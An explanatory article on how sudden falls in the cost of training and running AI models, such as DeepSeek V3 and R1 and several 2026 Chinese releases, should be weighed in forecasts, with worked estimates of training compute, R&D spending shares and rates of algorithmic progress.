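# How Sudden Drops in the Cost of AI Capabilities Should Change Forecasts

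## What exactly gets cheaper when an AI capability gets cheaper?

The cost of an AI capability is the money someone must spend to build, or to use, an AI system that performs at a given level. It has been falling for years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Now and then the fall looks sudden, because a company releases a model that matches recent leading systems at a small fraction of their reported cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in the winter of 2024–25, and several Chinese companies did it in 2026. Each time, forecasters and officials had to decide how much to revise their expectations about the arrival of more advanced AI, the demand for chips and the leading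 companies' advantage.

A cost drop, in the sense that matters for those decisions, is a fall in what it costs to train or use a model at a fixed capability level. The level can be a score on a benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) or the performance of a named older model. Total spending can rise while the cost of every fixed level falls. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). For the third quarter alone, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the figure at nearly $10 billion. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

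### How companies build and run a model

Most of the models in question are large language models, which write text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) splits "unbelievable" into the tokens "un", "believe" and "able". During training, a model processes text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report (2024).

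Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design activates only 37 billion of them for each token. Multiplying six by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running a finished model, called inference, is an expense separate from training. The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, while whoever operates the model pays for inference with every request.

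Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Developers sometimes withhold their strongest models, and outside comparisons then cover only the public frontier. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it without paying for the training. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests to it.

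### Four costs that headlines mix

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Many striking headlines cite its cost, such as the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

Total research and development spending is much larger than the cost of the final training run because it also covers experiments, failed runs, data, salaries and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Comparing one company's spending on final runs with another's total research compute spending can therefore make the first look ten times cheaper, even if both are equally efficient.

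The third quantity is what a provider spends on running the model, mostly for chip time and electricity. The fourth is the inference price, which is what the customer pays, including whatever margin the provider can get. From press reports on Anthropic's 2025 accounts, Epoch AI derived about $2.7 billion of inference compute against $4.5 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 40%. The split is approximate. Adding $4.1 billion for research compute gives $6.8 billion, whereas the company's prospectus later gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). Still, a margin of that size lets a provider cut its price substantially without finding a cheaper way to run the model. Providers have less room to do this with open-weight models, since rival hosts can offer the same model for less.

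Providers charge per token, but customers want completed tasks, and a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price per task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $4.40 per million output tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Willison, a software developer who reviews new models on his blog, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it uses about 43,000 output tokens per task, more than other leading open-weight models. Its output therefore costs about 19 cents per task, and a model with a higher price per token could cost less per task if it used fewer tokens.

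The accounts of MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, show how much the four quantities can differ within one company. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, customers paid MiniMax $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and the compute to serve them cost $38 million. Research compute cost $142 million, and staff cost $48 million. Denain and Wu put final training runs at about 23% of MiniMax's research compute over a slightly different period, which would be roughly $30 million. A reporter could accurately describe any of these figures as what MiniMax's AI costs.

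The four also don't have to move together. For instance, a developer can pay more to train a smaller model on far more text so that every later request costs less.

### Where a tenfold drop can come from

For training, a simple identity connects the pieces:

*training cost = (compute needed ÷ efficiency) × price of compute*

"Compute needed" is the number of FLOP it took to reach a capability level at a reference date. "Efficiency" is the factor by which better methods have since reduced that number. Pilz and colleagues write the same relation in the other direction, from investment to performance. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on hardware. Those operations yield a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₐ depends on algorithms.

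Denain and Wu estimate the dollar cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP one chip delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. A chip's hourly FLOP is its peak speed per second, times its utilisation (the share of that speed in actual use), times 3,600. At 25% utilisation, a run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little larger than V3's, needs 4 million hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which costs $8 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu consider 15% to 35% utilisation plausible for the main part of training, and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges the same run costs between about $4 million and $20 million, so even with an exact FLOP count, the dollar figure is uncertain by a factor of almost five.

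Now suppose that some capability level costs $100 million to train, as 50 million hours on a standard chip at $2 an hour. The cost can fall to $10 million in several ways:

| Source of the saving | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 million | $2.00 | $100 million |
| Algorithms ten times as efficient | 5 million | $2.00 | $10 million |
| Better data, so a tenth of the computation | 5 million | $2.00 | $10 million |
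| Training on a stronger model's outputs | 5 million | $2.00 | $10 million |
| Hardware at a tenth of the price | 50 million | $0.20 | $10 million |
| A mixture: 2.5× from algorithms, 2× from data, 1.6× from a stronger model's outputs, 20% off hardware | 6.25 million | $1.60 | $10 million |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart, and three of them look identical even to someone who knows the chip-hours. The mixture is the most realistic row. Because the factors multiply, four ordinary improvements in the same release can look like one breakthrough. Developers' own figures often combine them. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, says its Kimi K3 model has a 2.5-fold gain in "scaling efficiency" over its predecessor, which it attributes to architectural changes and better training and data recipes.

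Better hardware can explain only a small part of a tenfold drop in cost that happens within a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price-performance of machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes more than six and a half years.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Unlike the other routes, it requires that someone has already paid for the stronger model. The savings can be very large. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. The teacher may be the developer's own, as when DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from its R1 series into V3, or a competitor's. Either way, the cost of training the student doesn't include the cost of the teacher.

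### Who gains when efficiency rises

Researchers multiply training compute by efficiency to get effective compute, which is how much computation it would have taken to train the same model with the methods available at a reference date. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability level because it costs less. The performance effect is that an actor with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before.

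Suppose one developer has $1 billion to spend on training and another has $10 million. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and efficiency then rises tenfold for everyone.

| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer ($1 billion) | 90 | 100 |
| Small developer ($10 million) | 70 | 80 |
| Cost of reaching a score of 80 | $100 million | $10 million |

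The small developer can now afford a score of 80, which used to cost ten times its budget. This access effect gets the news coverage. Meanwhile, the large developer has moved from 90 to 100 for the same money, and the gap between them is still 20 points.

This result depends on assumptions that Pilz and colleagues state and later relax: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from the improvement, and nobody uses a model that someone else trained. If the large developer keeps its improved methods secret, the gap widens to 30 points. A ceiling on useful performance narrows the gap. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then the leader in that task has had almost nothing to gain from greater efficiency.

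Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, so the assumption of equal benefit fails. Suppose the whole tenfold gain comes from training on the large developer's outputs. The small developer still rises to 80, but the large one has no stronger teacher to learn from and stays at 90, so the gap halves. After the same drop in the cost of scoring 80, the lead may therefore hold or shrink, depending on where the saving came from.

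### The episodes, and what people concluded from them

Five releases account for most of the discussion:

- December 2024: DeepSeek released V3 with open weights. In the company's own tests it performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading closed models of the time.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later, shares in American chip companies fell sharply.
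- April 2026: DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, again with open weights. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, called it "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".
- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which took first place among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best public American models on several tests, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks.

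Of these, only V3 became famous for its training cost. The 2026 releases stood out more for their low prices to customers, though the models were still substantial projects. The larger version of V4 activates 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to Song's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. By the rule of thumb above, that is about three times the training compute of V3.

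People drew a wide range of conclusions, some of them contradictory. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains why timelines might shorten. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fast, leading companies could build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) with much less compute, and so sooner. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3, arguing that strong open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, which leaves them less to invest in the next generation and delays the most transformative systems.

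Investors who sold chip shares in January 2025 were betting that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. After Kimi K3, the worry shifted to the AI companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes the concern that businesses can get most of what they need from cheap models, which would make it hard to justify the premium prices of American models and the investment behind them.

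Others read the drops as evidence about how fast capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. After Kimi K3, Interconnects shortened its estimate of the gap between the leading models and their open-weight or Chinese followers from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and argued that most people should raise their probability that China takes the lead outright. It also judged that distillation from American models had contributed little. American developers see distillation as a larger factor. According to USCC, Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to extract knowledge from their models on a large scale.

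Interconnects credits the Chinese companies with real skill but attributes much of their low costs to the fact that they are mostly catching up, which costs less than going first. Denain and Wu explain that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader can skip the search and pay mainly for the final training run. The low cost of reaching last year's frontier would then be weak evidence of what it costs to move beyond this year's.

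## What do reported training costs leave out?

DeepSeek calculated V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $5.6 million is an estimated rental cost, not an amount anyone paid. At an assumed $3 an hour, the reported cost of the same training would have been $8.4 million.

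About 96% of the chip-hours went to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours and a little under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000 chip-hours. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took only 5,000.

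DeepSeek stated the main exclusion beside the total, which leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model and train it again to measure how much that component contributes.) V3 took two of its main efficiency features from the company's earlier V2 model, so the total also excludes the cost of inventing and testing them. It excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data because it counts only chip time. It also lists no cost for training V3's teacher from the R1 series.

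### The $294,000 model

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. A revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later appeared in Nature and gave a figure of $294,000. CTV News reported this as the amount DeepSeek had spent on training R1, "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with a forecast that a new model could one day cost $100 billion, but added that the underlying model had cost about another $6 million.

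The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek did to V3 after pre-training. The company started with the pre-trained model, V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and logic, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This first produced an experimental model, R1-Zero, which took 512 chips about 198 hours to train. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then used 5,000 chip-hours to generate training examples and another 41,000 to train R1 itself.

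| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 long-input training | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The reinforcement learning stage accounts for 5% of the chip time behind R1. It cost little partly because the base model, V3, was already good. Epoch AI explains that reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already performs well, because a weak model seldom produces a correct answer to reward. A developer without a model like V3 could not have achieved R1's abilities for $294,000.

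This smaller figure is also incomplete. The cost table omits DeepSeek's first trials of the method, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older A100 chips. It also omits the cost of the human annotators who checked the model's written reasoning before DeepSeek used it as training data.

### Did DeepSeek understate the chip-hours?

In early 2025, many people suspected that V3 took far more computation to train than DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can check this because a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on largely determine the computation required.

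V3's size and training text imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule of thumb. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which take less work to process than the usual 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI puts the H800's peak speed in that format at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, the chips could have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours. The pre-training run therefore needed about 23% of that maximum, which is an ordinary utilisation. If DeepSeek had used ten times as many chip-hours on the same text as it reported, utilisation would have been 2.3%, which is remarkably inefficient.

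Epoch AI found 23% unimpressive and argued that the run cost so much because mixture-of-experts models are hard to train. DeepSeek spread V3's "experts", the sub-networks that take turns processing tokens, over many chips, so the intermediate results for each token had to travel between them. By Epoch AI's pessimistic estimate, just one part of that traffic would have kept the cluster's network busy for more than 11 days. DeepSeek put much of its engineering effort into reducing this traffic and overlapping it with computation.

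Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published weights, but the check also relies on the number of training tokens, for which DeepSeek is the only source. Epoch AI considered DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this scale. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets a similar figure, 13.4 trillion, by applying a well-known guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter to the model's 671 billion parameters. The paper's formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The match may be partly luck, though, because the guideline comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

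*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3 or worse. That is 11 times DeepSeek's total for V3. Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters for each token, 405 billion compared with V3's 37 billion. Since the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, we would expect this difference in design to produce a gap in GPU hours of roughly this size. The remarkable thing about V3 is how well it performs with so few active parameters, which anyone can test by running it.

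The method is less reliable for reinforcement learning. Before DeepSeek published R1's cost, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. Epoch AI assumed that each training step used about 65,000 answers, which it flagged as its largest uncertainty. DeepSeek later reported using 512. That correction alone would have cut the estimate about a hundredfold, but the true cost was about a third of the estimate, so the chips must have worked at a far lower utilisation than Epoch AI had assumed. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers token by token, which uses the chips inefficiently. As developers put more of their computation into this stage, outsiders will find it harder to estimate costs from FLOP.

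### What DeepSeek had spent altogether

The chip-hours reported for V3 are credible, but the more serious dispute concerned the costs they leave out. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the $6 million headline to quoting one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800. They were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and they estimated that all its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate.

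These numbers are compatible with DeepSeek's. A cluster of 2,048 chips is 4% of 50,000, and 2.8 million chip-hours is less than 1% of what 50,000 chips can supply in a year. But saying that V3 "really" cost $1.6 billion would be just as misleading, because DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which uses them for trading. DeepSeek also uses the chips to serve customers and will use them to train other models for years.

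The SemiAnalysis totals are also less certain than the figure they were meant to correct. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself, so there was no prospectus to check them against. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that the original R1 paper omitted the compute because disclosing it would reveal more chips than DeepSeek's account suggested. The figure disclosed later, 512 chips for less than two weeks, counted against that inference.

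### Comparing final runs with final runs

Press accounts often compared the cost of V3's final training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models V3 matched in DeepSeek's tests, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20–50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3's final run, rather than several hundred times as much. Amodei runs a competitor, gave no exact number and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but he had little reason to exaggerate his own company's training costs.

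Estimates of training compute give a similar ratio for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched, at about 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is explicitly a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the additional training was small by comparison. Epoch AI separately estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even if both assumptions hold, o1 could have used 2.5 to 12.5 times as much compute as R1.

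A tenfold saving on a final training run would be a real achievement, but it is a much smaller claim than the one many readers took away in January 2025. Part of the saving would come from training later, when better methods were available.

### How much goes on experiments

Companies rarely publish enough to show how much more their full research costs than the final training run, and the available evidence comes from only three companies.

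Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up roughly $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in compute spending. It based the total on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost. Epoch AI assumed its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, and the middle of those ranges gives nearly $400 million.

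The other two companies are MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared a year of that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's models, assuming a one-quarter gap between training and release.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
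| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares of spending are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's research spending covers only computing services bought from others, so counting its own hardware would lower its share. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

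Even with these errors, the pattern is evidence about how much it costs to catch up. If followers can skip much of the search for what works, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The accounts do show that copying did not make experiments unnecessary for these two followers, since each spent several times as much on other research computation as on the models it released.

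If DeepSeek's split was similar, it used between $25 million and $58 million of research compute for every V3-sized final run ($5.6 million divided by the highest and lowest of the three shares). This is a crude extrapolation, and the true number could be higher because DeepSeek developed several of V3's main techniques itself. But the range is probably a better guide to V3's development cost than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion.

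### Figures for the 2026 models

Forecasters have less information about the more recent releases. Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K3's training but did not disclose the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the chip-hours for the main pre-training run, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pre-training from one release to the next, counts hardware as disclosed only when a developer states both the type and the amount, a standard that V3 meets and K3 does not.

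Moonshot disclosed enough for a conditional estimate. K3 activates about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, the amount reported for DeepSeek's larger V4 model, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as V3. The run would cost between $25 million and $115 million on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, assuming the same ranges for utilisation and rental prices as before. Half as many tokens would halve both numbers. The same calculation for V4 gives about 10²⁵ FLOP and $12 million to $54 million. The developers reported the model sizes, but the dollar amounts are outside estimates and cover only the final runs.

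The broadest claim about this generation is a UBS estimate that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, reported by Li (2026) in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*. Li attributes the difference to smaller models, designs that activate fewer parameters, better use of chips, and cheaper electricity and data centres. Li does not specify which models UBS compared, or whether "train" includes anything beyond the final run. A tenth is plausible for final runs, given the estimates for R1 and o1, but a claim about what the companies spend to develop their models would need a different kind of evidence.

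K3's training cost can't be inferred from its price. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that K3, unlike R1, "was not priced as a discount substitute" for the leading models. A high price could reflect high training costs, high operating costs or what customers will pay.

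The R1 mistake could also easily recur. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a post-trained version of K3. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 in much the same way. Any cost later quoted for K3.1 Pro alone would have to be added to the cost of K3.

### Which figure answers which question

The cost of the final run is the right starting point for estimating what it would take to repeat a published method. Reproducing R1 with DeepSeek's methods would take about $5.9 million of chip time at $2 per chip-hour, a figure that helps show how many organisations could afford such a model once its methods are public. They would also need the prepared data and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart V3's pre-training from an earlier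 point, but a less experienced team should not count on that.

Becoming a developer that regularly releases competitive models costs much more, because a new company must pay for experiments, failures and staff every year. MiniMax's $141 million and Z.ai's $216 million are the best guides, since they come from the companies' own listing documents and cover about a year of research compute, though not salaries. The hardware estimate for DeepSeek suggests that a company buying its own chips might need several hundred million dollars before it begins.

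The cost of advancing the frontier is closer to a leading company's whole research budget than to a reported training cost, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will matter. The clearest estimate is the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, but that figure is already out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this includes the cost of serving customers.

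The available estimates put the Chinese developers' advantage on final training runs at around a factor of ten or less. The gap in spending on research compute is wider. OpenAI spent 23 times as much in 2024 as Z.ai did over a partly overlapping year, and 35 times as much as MiniMax. But OpenAI's spending included developing the first reasoning models, while the others could begin their own knowing that the idea worked.

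## How fast was the compute needed for a given capability already falling?

A model that costs a tenth as much to train as its predecessors is surprising only if costs were not already falling about that fast. They fall mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning that better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Most published estimates put this reduction between 2× and 60× a year. A tenfold saving would take more than three years at 2× a year and less than seven months at 60×.

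Researchers often report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every *T* months, it halves 12/*T* times a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/*T*). A halving time of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8×, and a halving time of 2 months gives 2^6, or 64×.

### Two ways to measure it

In the direct method, a researcher picks a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and lists the models that reached it in order of release. The researcher keeps each model that used less training compute than all the earlier ones, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. The slope gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and the model that used the least compute a year later used 10²⁴, the factor is 10×.

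This method assumes little, but each line rests on only a few models, so one unusual pair can skew its slope. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

The statistical method fits one equation to many models at once. A simple version is:

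*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the logarithm of the compute needed for the same capability falls by Δ*b*/*k*, so the compute itself falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). This method uses far more of the available data, but the result depends heavily on *k*. If the estimate of *k* is too low, Δ*b* will include some of the improvement that came from larger training runs.

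### The main estimates

The usual starting figure, about 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a standard text. They began with a known relation:

*loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

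*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set. The other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by a constant percentage every year, and estimated those percentages from the data.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. A later recalculation with updated data widened that interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. It also implies a total gain of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, yet they found no gain as large as 10,000× in their data.

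Loss on a standard text is a narrow measure, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gets around these problems by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

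They then applied the simple equation above. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because such models share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. The estimate ranges from 1× to 50× depending on the Llama family.

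Other methods in the same paper gave very different results. Estimating *k* from all the models with known compute lowered the estimated rate for leading models to 2.7× a year. A single regression on compute and release date gave 20×. The direct method gave a median of 10×, but results for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to 400×.

The highest of the prominent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's capability index. Across capability levels, the median rate at which the compute needed fell was 16× a year. The average, weighted by Scher's confidence in each rate, was about 60×. His overall estimate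 was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

A commenter on Scher's analysis argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe both used far more compute than they needed, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

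Other objections were harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks in the index. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. In Scher's own comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart, the later model scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute but wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the tests. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress, and expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year.

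Anson Ho, who was first author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed was falling 10× a year, counting post-training as well as pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that several methods would all show rapid progress by coincidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI derived a rate of 2× to 5× a year from that improvement.

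| Estimate | Models | Method | Yearly factor | Range | Time for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly 2023–2025 | Statistical | 6× | 1× to 50× | 15 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Direct | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (around a best guess of 20×) | 7 to 10 months |
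| Epoch AI, 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95% intervals and others are 80% intervals. Still, on any of the central estimates, a tenfold reduction in compute would be ordinary relative to a two-year-old model, but unusual relative to a model released a few months earlier, even if the compute needed were falling 60× a year.

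### Differences between developers

The researcher Parker Whitfill identified a problem that could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction. The equation allows methods to improve over time, but it treats all developers at a given date as equally good. If the developers with the best methods also spend the most on compute, some of the advantage from their methods will be attributed to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too slow. If developers with weak methods spend more to compensate, compute will look less useful than it is, and the estimate will be too fast. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho described the criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

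In a discussion below Byrnes' *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a commenter pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of their compute. Judging by release dates alone, one would conclude that algorithms had become ten times worse in two years. Byrnes suggested that DeepMind had better data, including about 20 times as much text from books.

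The direct method has the same problem. DeepSeek's V3 took about an eleventh as many chip-hours to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. At that rate, the chip-hours needed would fall by a factor of more than 300 in a year. But most of the difference came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek was already using before Meta released its model. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the two companies' different choices and is weak evidence of how much the field learned between the releases.

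### Gains that grow with scale

Even an accurate yearly factor would not identify what had improved. If efficiency rose 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models' designs are fairly similar.

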